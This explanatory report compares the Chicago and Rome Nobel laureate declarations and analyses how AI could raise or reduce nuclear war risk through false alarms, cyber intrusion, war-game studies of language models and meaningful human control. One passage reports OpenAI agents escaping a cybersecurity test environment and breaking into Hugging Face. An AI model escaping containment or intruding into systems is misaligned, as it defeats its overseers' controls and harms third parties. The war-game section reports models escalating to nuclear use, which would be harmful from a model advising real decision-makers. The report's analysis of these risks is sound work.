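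UChicago News also reports that the group called for AI-assisted monitoring of nuclear tests. The declaration contains no such request, but someone may have raised it in the discussions.

### Lindau, two weeks before the Assembly

The Lindau appeal of 1 July 2026 was a panel discussion at which Gross, Schmidt and the chemistry laureate W. E. Moerner presented the Chicago recommendations to about 600 young scientists. The organisers also issued a press release. Moerner picked out four demands: an end to nuclear testing, a successor to New START, talks that include China, and continuous, meaningful human control of nuclear decisions.

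The press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings led with Gross's estimate that the yearly risk of nuclear war is about 2%. Gross also argued that deterrence has no stable outcome once there are three or more nuclear powers. That is too strong as a general rule, because the world has had at least three since the 1950s without a nuclear war. Stability may still become harder to maintain as more countries build large arsenals.

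Schmidt's priorities were more modest. When a journalist asked him for one realistic step leaders could take within a year, he chose a successor to New START, with both countries keeping to the old limits in the meantime. *The world needs you* (Konsevych, 2026) also reports that Schmidt challenged the young scientists to find ways to persuade the world to act. One group proposed that players at the football World Cup final appear under the slogan "Life, Not Nukes".

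Moerner called the two-person rule a core position of the Chicago group and said that handing nuclear decisions entirely to autonomous systems was unacceptable. The Rome Declaration, issued fifteen days later, did not include the rule.

### From Chicago to Rome

| Subject | Chicago Declaration | Rome Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | stronger human control and oversight | no automated final decision; a treaty against "reckless integration" |
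| Who decides | at least two people | no rule |
| Time to decide | longer | longer, with lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning |
| Arms control talks | specific requests to Russia, the United States and China | a general request to nuclear-armed states |
| Global treaties | the NPT | the NPT and the TPNW |
| Elimination | the only way to remove the risk, but not one of the 14 requests | negotiations "within an agreed and time-bound framework" |
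| Attacks on nuclear systems | no request | no cyber operations against them; fail-safe reviews |
| AI development | talks between states | published principles, liability, limits on self-improvement, a coordinated slowdown |
| Testing, missile defence, space | one request on each | no request |

It is easier to check whether states have done what the Chicago Declaration asks. An observer can tell whether Russia and the United States have begun negotiating a successor to New START, or whether a state has ratified the test-ban treaty. It is much harder to tell whether nuclear-armed states in general have reduced the role of their weapons. The Rome Declaration is less precise in this respect because it leaves out the names of countries and treaties. New START had expired by then, but Schmidt's answer at Lindau shows that its limits were still a current proposal.

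The Rome Declaration is more specific about the readiness of nuclear forces. The Chicago signatories asked for more time for leaders but did not explain how they would get it. The Rome Declaration names the postures that leave leaders so little time, including launch on warning, and asks states to move away from them.

The Rome Declaration also gave the elimination of nuclear weapons more prominence, opening its principle on disarmament with it. The Chicago signatories had stated it as a long-term goal in a sentence introducing a list of "pragmatic actions". The most likely reason for the change is that IPPNW, which puts abolition first, helped to initiate the Rome meeting. Some of the Chicago organisers may have welcomed it. Hallberg told Physics Today in 2025 that the total elimination of nuclear weapons was the only way to avoid catastrophe, although she also considered the Chicago steps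 "urgent and realistic".

Nobel laureates had already appealed for abolition more directly than the Rome participants did. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a group of peace laureates including the Dalai Lama and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War signed a letter asking every country to support the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They also asked Russia and NATO to rule out using nuclear weapons in the war (Common Dreams, 2022). The Rome participants asked states only to strengthen the treaty's "norms".

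A smaller difference is that the Rome Declaration rejects fear as a basis for lasting security without conceding that fear of nuclear war has helped to preserve some stability. The first Mainau Declaration made that concession in 1955, and the Chicago text repeated it, borrowing the phrase "We do not deny." All three groups still reached the same conclusion, because they believed that fear would eventually fail. But an official who believes in deterrence may take the Chicago text more seriously than the Rome Declaration, because the Chicago text acknowledges the best argument against its position before answering it.

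The Chicago signatories also called measures for strategic stability "a global public good". The text that the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly first released included a request to "strengthen strategic stability", which may have been left over from the Chicago appeal.

### What has lasted since 1955, and what is new

Near the end, the Chicago and Rome declarations both quote Russell and Einstein's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Both then close with an identical sentence about the survival of future generations, which the Rome drafters evidently took from Chicago. In 1955 "the rest" meant the quarrel between communists and anti-communists, and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked both sides to give up war over it. The manifesto's next sentence promised "a new Paradise" if people could do this and warned of "universal death" if they could not. The recent declarations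 leave that sentence out, and neither asks governments to abolish war, so the quotation now supports a narrower programme.

Another recurring belief is that the world has been lucky to avoid nuclear war. The 2024 signatories wrote that people had been "very lucky", and the Chicago group warned that the luck would run out. From Russell onwards, the organisers have also counted on public opinion. In Chicago, Gross called the recommendations "great" but said nothing would happen without political will. He thought earlier progress had come because large numbers of frightened people demanded it.

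None of the earlier appeals in this series had religious hosts, though the Pontifical Academy of Sciences had brought scientists together on nuclear war in 1982. The Chicago signatories had already asked "communities of faith" to put pressure on leaders, and cardinals helped lead the Assembly.

A larger change was that people who build AI took part. Pugwash lists both "AI industry representatives" and "AI workers concerned with the current development of AI" among the participants. Like the physicists of 1955, they know the technology firsthand. But Hahn and Born were warning about weapons that governments controlled, while a researcher at an AI company may be asking for limits on an employer's main business.

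Earlier laureates had little reason to address companies in their appeals, because governments built the nuclear arsenals. The Rome participants make demands of private firms because companies now build frontier AI. Firms could meet some of these demands, such as publishing the principles that guide their models, without waiting for governments. Others, including liability and a slowdown that competitors can verify, would need new laws or agreements.

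## How could AI make nuclear war more likely?

The Rome Declaration gives no evidence that AI raises the risk of nuclear war, but specialists have described several ways it could. AI could leave leaders less time to decide, add errors to early warning, help intruders get into command systems, spread fabricated information in a crisis, or find weapons that a state depends on hiding. As far as governments have disclosed, AI has not yet caused a nuclear crisis. Each of these scenarios combines something that has already happened, often without AI, with a prediction about what people would do next.

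### Less time to decide

AI could reduce the time leaders have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces that use it to find targets and plan strikes may fight a conventional war so quickly that leaders face the question of nuclear use within hours instead of days. Software may also produce more warnings than staff can check. A leader who believes the other side's systems are faster may then act before anyone has worked out which warnings are real.

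Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and planning, but the later steps towards nuclear war are conjecture. Gryazin argues in the European Leadership Network commentary on the declaration that AI, cyber capabilities and space systems together make it harder to tell a technical fault from manipulated data or a deliberate attack. Leaders would then need more time to check a warning when they had less time available. The argument is plausible, but Gryazin gives no example from a real nuclear crisis.

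AI might also save time by processing sensor data faster. But Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which reports a discussion among 20 specialists, warns that crews could lose that time checking the software's output.

David Gross thinks the short deadline causes the problem. In *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, an interview with Ghose, he predicted that a military with 20 minutes to respond would find it very hard not to let AI decide, because AI acts so fast, even though it sometimes "hallucinates" (produces false information).

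### Errors in early warning

A false alarm could lead to war in four steps. Sensors pick up something harmless, software classifies it as an attack, the crew accepts the result, and a leader who plans to launch on warning gives the order. Automation bias makes the crew more likely to accept a wrong result. The first two steps have happened several times without modern AI.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

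On 3 June 1980, American warning screens showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Again, the sensors had detected no missiles. A cheap computer chip had failed and was putting twos into messages that should have contained only zeros.

In the Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not be sure. He did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

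In the two American cases, doubt led people to check a second source of information. Software could do that too, if its designers had it compare the sensors. Petrov also relied on his expectation that a war would begin with many missiles, which no sensor could have given him. Designers would have to build that expectation into the software, and an enemy who learned of it could exploit it by attacking with only a few missiles.

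More accurate software would not necessarily have helped in 1979. The error was in the source of the data, which came from an exercise and were meant to look like a real attack. Even a program that recognised attacks perfectly would have reported one.

These cases show that warning systems can fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that forces may start moving before anyone finds the fault. They do not prove that people reliably catch false alarms, since historians can study them only because the people involved got it right in time. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything, so his superiors would still have had to believe a wrong report from him.

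### Why most alarms are likely to be false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose one alert period in 10,000 contains a real attack, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other periods. Over 10,000 periods, the system will on average detect 0.99 real attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. If *p* is the chance of an attack in a given period, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

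| Warning system | Real alarms per 10,000 periods | False alarms per 10,000 periods | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 1% of periods | 0.99 | 100 | about 1% |
| False alarms in 0.1% of periods | 0.99 | 10 | about 9% |
| Two independent systems, each with 1%, must agree | 0.98 | 1 | about 50% |

Improving the software tenfold makes each alarm much more likely to be real, but ten out of eleven are still false. Adding a second system no better than the first helps more than the tenfold improvement, but only if the two systems fail for different reasons. If they always make the same mistakes, the share of real alarms falls back to about 1%.

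AI could weaken that independence. An armed force might use one model to combine satellite and radar data into a single assessment, replacing two separate ones. Separate models might also share blind spots if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. Developers would have to rely on simulations because nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

The calculation also shows why a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. If a leader has good reason to think the chance of an attack is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, half the alarms from the first system in the table would be real. A crew would then find it much harder to dismiss an alarm that they would rightly dismiss in a quiet week, even though the sensors and software are just as reliable.

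### Attacks on command systems

AI would increase the danger of intrusions into nuclear command networks by helping more attackers find weaknesses, and find them faster. An intruder could cut the links between sensors and leaders, insert false data or, least plausibly, send a launch order. Even an intruder who only wanted to spy could cause a crisis, because a government that discovers foreign software in its network cannot easily tell whether it is there for espionage or to prepare an attack. If the government fears losing the ability to retaliate, it may put its forces on higher alert or decide to use them early.

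In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The European Leadership Network commentary treats the breach as a warning, while accepting that it does not show that a language model could penetrate a nuclear command system. That seems right. Hugging Face is a company on the public internet, whereas armed forces isolate and guard their launch systems. But the breach did show that a developer can be wrong about what its own agents will do, so a military that connects such agents to its networks needs barriers that work even if the agents misbehave.

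No government appears to have reported a cyberattack that took away its control of nuclear weapons. That is weak evidence of safety, because a government would have strong reasons to hide such an attack. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the new American command systems will be easier or harder to break into than the old ones.

### Fabricated information in a crisis

Suppose someone uses AI to fake a video of a country's president announcing a nuclear strike, or a satellite image of its missiles leaving their bases. A rival has little time to check it and raises its alert level as a precaution. The first country sees these preparations, which it did nothing to cause, and responds with its own. By the time experts expose the fake, both governments are reacting to real military movements.

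A fake news story has already led to a nuclear threat without AI. In December 2016, a website published an invented story in which Israel threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry replied that the story was false, and nothing further happened.

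AI makes fakes such as fabricated videos cheaper and more convincing, but it does not clearly change any other step between a fake and a nuclear war. A government deciding whether to launch would look at its own sensors, which a video on social media does not affect. Fakes are more likely to matter before that decision, by angering the public or misleading leaders about the other side's intentions. They could also make leaders distrust genuine messages, including an opponent's assurance that a launch was an accident.

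### Finding hidden forces

States hide some of their nuclear weapons, mostly on submarines and mobile launchers, so that no enemy can destroy them all in a first strike. AI could help an enemy find these weapons by combining satellite images, underwater sound and intercepted signals. An enemy that thought it could find them all might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The country that owned them might fear such a strike and adopt a policy of launching on warning, or give local commanders authority to fire. Either response would make an accidental war more likely.

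*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a collection of essays, adds that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons. An attacker with good enough tracking might therefore try to destroy a nuclear arsenal with conventional missiles, and might expect less condemnation for it.

Only a modest part of this path has been documented. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to analyse images and video from drones. Finding vehicles on video is much easier than following submarines in deep water, and no government has publicly shown that it can follow submarines continuously.

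A first strike would also have to be almost perfect. If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, and each attempt were independent, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 35%. At 99% per submarine, it would be about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine would survive to retaliate. These numbers are illustrative, but a rational government would probably need extraordinary confidence in its tracking before it struck.

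The defender's fear is easier to provoke, because a government does not know exactly what its opponent can track and may change its own posture in response to a capability that does not exist. States with a few mobile missiles have more reason to worry than states with many submarines at sea. Of the five paths, this one seems the most likely to change how governments prepare for nuclear war, because they may respond to it years before any crisis.

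### What language models do in war games

At Lindau, W. E. Moerner referred to war games between AI systems in which the models "almost invariably escalated" towards the nuclear option, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings press release. The quoted words are the press office's paraphrase. In such games, language models (AI systems that generate text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) play national leaders or their advisers and choose from a list of possible actions.

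The early experiments do not support him. Rivera's group had one model play eight simulated countries that dealt with one another for 14 days. They tested five models, which developers have long since replaced. All five escalated at first, but the four trained to follow instructions and avoid harm seldom or never used nuclear weapons. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, used them far more often. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models.

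*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model, adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. The paper concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature. But the result also suggests that an equally short instruction might make a model more aggressive.

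Moerner was probably thinking of Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. In almost every game, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited attacks on military targets. Full-scale strategic war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a random "accident" built into the game raised to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

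Two larger studies came out in August 2026, after Moerner spoke. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models on whether to attack an opponent without nuclear weapons, using the same scenarios in four languages. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which of five levels of force models chose in 76 crises written by international relations experts.

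| Study | Models | Runs | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 10 per model and scenario | 0–0.21% of actions; about 7% for the model without safety training |
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 | 10 per setting | 0.08 actions per country per game; none with the de-escalation instruction |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | tactical use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 per model, scenario and language | 0–100% of runs |
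| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 5 per question, about 380,000 answers across all topics | under 2% of answers in crises; threats in 8–22% |

Some of these percentages are rates per action and others are rates per game. A game of 20 turns gives each side many chances to use a nuclear weapon, so a low rate per action can still produce a high rate per game. But the difference between Payne's results and those of Jensen's group is too large for this alone to explain, and much of it comes from the rules of the games.

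In Payne's game, the side that took the more aggressive action in a turn generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a side that held back was likely to lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in all of its games with a deadline but in only 17% of those without one. Touchent went further and made launching a guaranteed win with no possibility of retaliation, which removes the main reason real governments hold back.

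An experiment described in War on the Rocks changed the models' goal instead. In two rounds the models set their own aims and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third round the experimenters told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also reports less dramatic results. Nuclear use was usually limited, and most of the simulations ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

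Moerner's statement is therefore a fair summary of Payne's tournament but wrong about language models in general. The evidence supports the narrower claim that models often escalate when a game rewards it and that small changes can alter their choices. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In the crises that Jensen's group wrote, models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which would make it a poor adviser even if its average answer were cautious.

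The cause of the escalation remains uncertain. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the War on the Rocks experimenters Panda and Reddie (2026) blame training text that leans heavily towards coercion. Rivera's group had suggested something similar, reasoning that scholars write more about how wars escalate than about how they stop. Nobody has tested this explanation properly. People can escalate in war games too. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped persuade officials that they could not count on controlling a nuclear war. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which models were more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China, but Jensen's group had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

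None of these games reproduces a real command system. They put a model in the role of a president, so they cannot show how often warning software, which classifies sensor data, would mistake sunlight for a missile. They also leave out the officers, allies and advisers who might object to an order. Most importantly, they do not test what a human leader would do with a model's advice. The games are more relevant to a staff officer who asks a language model for options during a crisis, a realistic use that could influence the choices presented to the president.

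### How AI could reduce the risk

The false-alarm calculation also supports using AI. Software that cut false alarms tenfold would be a real help to a crew with a few minutes to judge a warning. It might learn to recognise reflected sunlight, or immediately flag when a screen showed missiles that no sensor had detected, as happened in 1980. Dismissing false warnings sooner would give leaders more time for the warnings that remained.

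The benefit depends on how an armed force uses the software. A program adds a check if it gives a separate opinion and the crew can still see the original data, but an existing check is lost if the program replaces the crew's own assessment. Keeping two independent assessments is slower and more expensive, so a military under pressure to save money or time might let the program replace the crew's.

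AI could also help states check whether others are keeping their agreements. The Pugwash workshop mentioned analysing satellite images, identifying possible nuclear tests, tracking weapons or materials as they change hands, and combining information from several sources. Such remote monitoring would be especially useful now that Russia and the United States no longer exchange data on their forces.

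States can still try to deceive monitoring software, and inspectors could not defend an accusation if they did not understand how the software had reached it. Better monitoring also cannot make an unwilling government comply. The hardest problem is that software able to count another country's mobile missiles from space may also be able to locate them for an attack. Parties to a treaty can agree on what each may observe, but without a treaty, the same surveillance may look like preparation for a first strike.

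Nobody can yet say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, because the most relevant systems are secret and have not been publicly compared with and without AI. The general claim that AI increases nuclear risk is therefore too broad. There is a much stronger case against particular uses, such as merging independent warnings into one assessment or relying on a language model for advice during a crisis.

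### Gross's estimate of 2% a year

If the chance of nuclear war stays at the 2% a year that Gross estimates, and each year is independent, the probability of avoiding war for *n* years is 0.98ⁿ. It falls to one half when *n* = ln 2 / −ln 0.98, or about 34 years. Gross calls this the "half-life" in his talks, by analogy with radioactive decay.

The arithmetic is correct, but Gross sometimes mislabels the result. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), he calls about 35 years the "mean lifetime" of today's children. At a 2% chance of war each year, that figure is the half-life, the time by which war is as likely as not to have happened. The average wait is 50 years, which is longer because a few very long waits pull it up.

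Little evidence supports Gross's 2% estimate. He starts from a figure of 1% a year, which he attributes to serious twentieth-century experts he does not name. He then doubles it because arms control treaties have lapsed, more countries have or want nuclear weapons, and Russia is fighting a major war in Europe. He told Ghose that the result was "crude" and "not a rigorous estimate", though he also thought it was conservative. The changes he cites are reasonable grounds for thinking the risk has risen, but they do not show that it has doubled. None of them involves AI, so the estimate cannot support the claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely.

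History does not settle the annual risk either. The world has had at least two rival nuclear powers since 1949, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in those 77 years. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of such a record would be about 46%. At 2% it would be 21%, and at 4% only about 4%. A constant risk well above 2% therefore looks unlikely, but 1% and 2% are both compatible with what happened. The cryptographer Martin Hellman likewise argues that nobody can distinguish 1% a year from 2%, but that analysts can still set upper and lower limits on the risk. The record may also make the risk look lower than it is, because people can look back on a peaceful record only if they have survived.

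Other estimates are lower. *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a guide for people considering work on the issue, puts the chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50%, or a steady 0.2–0.7% a year. Gross's figure implies 87% over a century. The guide also separates nuclear war from human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and it estimates the risk of the latter at around 0.01%. Gross tends to treat them as the same. He spoke of the half-life of "civilization" at Lindau and of "humanity" at a lecture in Erlangen, which Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* took to mean a 50% chance of extinction. His figure would support these claims only if every nuclear war destroyed civilization or humanity, and a war with a few tactical weapons might not.

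Even the lowest of these estimates implies a one-in-five chance of nuclear war within a century, which is reason enough to want to reduce the risk. But none of them is precise enough to show the effect of AI. If AI raised the yearly risk from 2% to 2.2%, the time it takes for the chance of war to reach 50% would fall from 34 years to 31, and nobody could tell from several more decades of peace whether that had happened.

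## What is meaningful human control of a launch decision?

Meaningful human control is control by people who understand a system's output, can challenge it, and have the time and authority to reject it. Governments and campaigners often ask for a simpler rule, a "human in the loop", which means that a person must approve any launch. Kimball told the Assembly that this rule is necessary but clearly insufficient. A person could approve a launch after software had selected the information, framed the options and used up most of the time available to decide.

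### A crisis that satisfies the rule

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are fighting a conventional war, and one of them is ready to launch on warning. Its satellites pick up heat that might come from missile engines. A program merges the satellite data with radar and intelligence reports and shows the warning crew a single result: 40 missiles, 96% confidence.

The ground radars have detected nothing. Developers trained the program on exercises in which attackers usually jammed the radars first, so it counts the lack of detections as further evidence of an attack. The crew cannot see this step. One officer finds the result odd, but reconstructing how the program reached it would take 15 minutes, and the crew has only two minutes.

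Meanwhile, a second program has drawn up three responses for the president, with its top recommendation first. All three are nuclear strikes, and waiting is not listed, because the program's designers asked only for ways to retaliate. The president asks whether the attack is real, and the briefing officer repeats the 96% figure. With four minutes left, the president chooses the first option.

A human made the final decision, as the Rome Declaration requires, but the president never learned that the radars had detected nothing. The 96% figure was also misleading. It may measure how closely the signals resemble a missile launch rather than the chance that an attack is under way. When real attacks are rare, even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms.

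This crisis is imaginary and assumes the worst at every step, but some of its parts are less far-fetched. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. The remark does not mention missile warning. Kimball also cites Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that using AI to merge sources may give leaders "false confidence" in what they see.

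### What people would need

Specialists in computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry discussed this problem at the Pugwash workshop in Rome on 13 July. According to the workshop's report, someone who formally approves a recommendation at the end of the process may have only "nominal" control. Control is meaningful only if decision-makers understand the systems they use, can challenge the output, have access to independent assessments, and have the authority and time to reject the AI's recommendation. The report records a range of views and is not a consensus statement.

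Nikita Gryazin proposed a similar minimum in the European Leadership Network commentary two weeks later. He says explicitly that leaders must know which assessments AI produced, which the workshop report does not, but he does not include the report's requirement for independent assessments. Leaders need both safeguards, because they may not think to question an AI assessment if they mistake it for the judgement of experienced officers, and if they do question it, they need other evidence to check it against.

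The table turns the combined conditions into questions and applies them to the imaginary crisis.

| Condition | Question | In the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Do people know which assessments AI produced? | The crew knew, but the president heard only a number |
| Understanding | Do they know what the output means and when the system fails? | Nobody explained what the 96% measured |
| Challenge | Can they examine the assumptions behind it? | The program did not display its assumption about jamming |
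| Independent evidence | Can they consult a source the program has not processed? | The radar data reached them only through the program |
| Authority | Can they reject the result, or wait? | The president could, but the list did not offer waiting |
| Time | Can they do all this before the deadline? | No |

Time is the hardest condition to meet, because meeting the others takes time and a US president has only minutes to decide. A government that plans to launch on warning may therefore be unable to meet all six conditions, whatever software it uses. Gryazin recommends hotlines that let leaders ask an opponent what is happening, and de-alerting, which means keeping weapons less ready so that they take longer to launch. A president can also gain time by waiting until a warhead lands, so any list of options should include waiting.

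Emelia Probasco, who studies military AI at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, told the Assembly that people also need preparation, including training, certification, regular exercises and engineers who work alongside military units. At 26, she operated the Tomahawk missile and the Aegis missile-defence system, then among the most autonomous weapons in the US armed forces. She argued that any state unwilling to pay for this preparation has already delegated the decision to the machine. That goes a little too far, since an untrained person can still refuse, though they would have little basis for judging when to do so.

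Preparation also affects whom it is fair to blame. *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, 2026) quotes W. E. Moerner asking about AI, "If it makes a mistake – who is accountable?" A rule that a person must approve each launch identifies someone to hold accountable, but Probasco considers this accountability only in a "thin sense" if nobody prepared that person for the job.

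She also objected to the phrase "machine speed", because a military decision has many parts and AI doesn't have to speed up all of them. Software could find evidence faster and leave people more time to weigh it. But commanders would have to reserve the saved time for that purpose, or they might expect a decision sooner.

### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because a machine gave no alert, or to act on its advice when that advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites the example of two 2003 accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence system. Faults in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, as did an established practice of relying on its automatic settings.

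People can also trust machines too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. A rule requiring officers always to doubt the machine would therefore also be dangerous.

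Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, to measure how readily people change their minds. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI program and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training.

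With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence, because people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but do not yet know its limits. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

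These rates measure how much people relied on advice, which differs from automation bias because some of them were switching to the right answer. The participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

In the second experiment, in 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey.

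| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than people | +27 points | −7 points |

Sensibly, the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias than the public. They suggest that military education helped, but say they cannot prove it did.

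A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft and so needed less advice. They also took the survey three years later, after tools like ChatGPT had become common, and more of them had studied science or engineering. The experiment gives some reassurance that officers are not unusually gullible, but it does not show which part of their education to copy.

The results apply best to warning crews, who also classify uncertain signals under time pressure. But crews work in teams and follow procedures, and they cannot practise on real nuclear attacks. The cadets were also training to be Army officers, while the Air Force and Navy operate American nuclear weapons.

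Neither experiment provides much evidence about how presidents would behave. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly low-ranking personnel do it. They also cite research showing that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, so a president might trust an AI warning too little.

In earlier work that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is the most worrying finding for nuclear crews, because they might be least prepared to doubt a warning program that had performed perfectly in years of exercises.

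### What a fail-safe review would examine

NTI's *Support for Space Security and Stability*, a statement informed by talks with nuclear-armed states in 2024 and 2025, suggests fail-safe reviews to protect against unauthorised use, accidental escalation and false warnings of attack. Each country can carry out a review without its rivals' agreement.

Together, the wider review that Gryazin recommends and the technical protections that the Pugwash workshop suggested give a reviewer at least five things to examine:

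- **Data.** Could someone corrupt what goes into the program or what comes out? Reviewers could secretly feed exercise data into a copy of the warning system, as happened by accident in the live system in 1979, and see whether the crew notices.
- **Faults.** Would a failure be visible? A program that turned the inconsistent missile counts of 1980 into one plausible total might have hidden the broken chip.
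- **Interruption.** Can people stop an automated process in time? The workshop also mentioned interlocks, devices that block an action until someone has met set conditions.
- **Responsibility.** Does a named person still answer for each decision, and can the people who receive an order confirm that it is genuine?
- **Updates.** Can a supplier change the software without telling the crew? If so, people who trained on one version may face a crisis with another that behaves differently, and the last review may be out of date.

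Reviewers would need to understand both nuclear operations and AI, and few people do. The Pugwash report notes that AI companies often lack expertise on nuclear issues, while governments need to understand commercial AI better. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, is meant to produce specific options for making AI safer in nuclear operations.

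The main weakness of a fail-safe review is that the state examines itself. Its findings would be secret because they would show an enemy where to attack, but secrecy also lets a government ignore them. A review is still worth having, because no government wants to launch its weapons by mistake.

### One leader can also be wrong

A president could meet all six conditions and still start a nuclear war out of anger, fear or bad judgement, because human control determines only who makes the decision. This objection is particularly serious where one person has sole authority to order a launch, as in the United States. Kimball himself raised it, telling the Assembly that the world is already vulnerable to irrational behaviour by the few people who hold that power. Probasco pointed out that people in war are sometimes tired, scared or angry.

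Human fallibility is a better argument for adding a second person to a launch decision than for automating it. Nobody could establish in advance that a well-designed machine would be safer, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test it on, and language models in war games have changed their choices after small changes to the instructions. An automatic launcher would also remove the last person able to refuse.

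The Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War reasoned this way in Chicago when it called for a two-person rule. Moerner repeated at Lindau that at least two people must take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. When someone asked why there had been no nuclear war, he answered, "Cooler heads prevailed" (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings). Under sole authority, a calmer person in the room can advise the president but has no right to stop the order.

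The two-person rule works best when the second person has separate evidence and is independent of the first. Suppose each of two leaders would wrongly approve a launch in one false alarm out of ten. If both must agree and they judge independently, they would wrongly approve a launch in only one false alarm out of a hundred. But if both relied on the same faulty AI assessment, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the rate could rise towards one in ten. A deputy who owed the job to the president and always deferred would add no protection.

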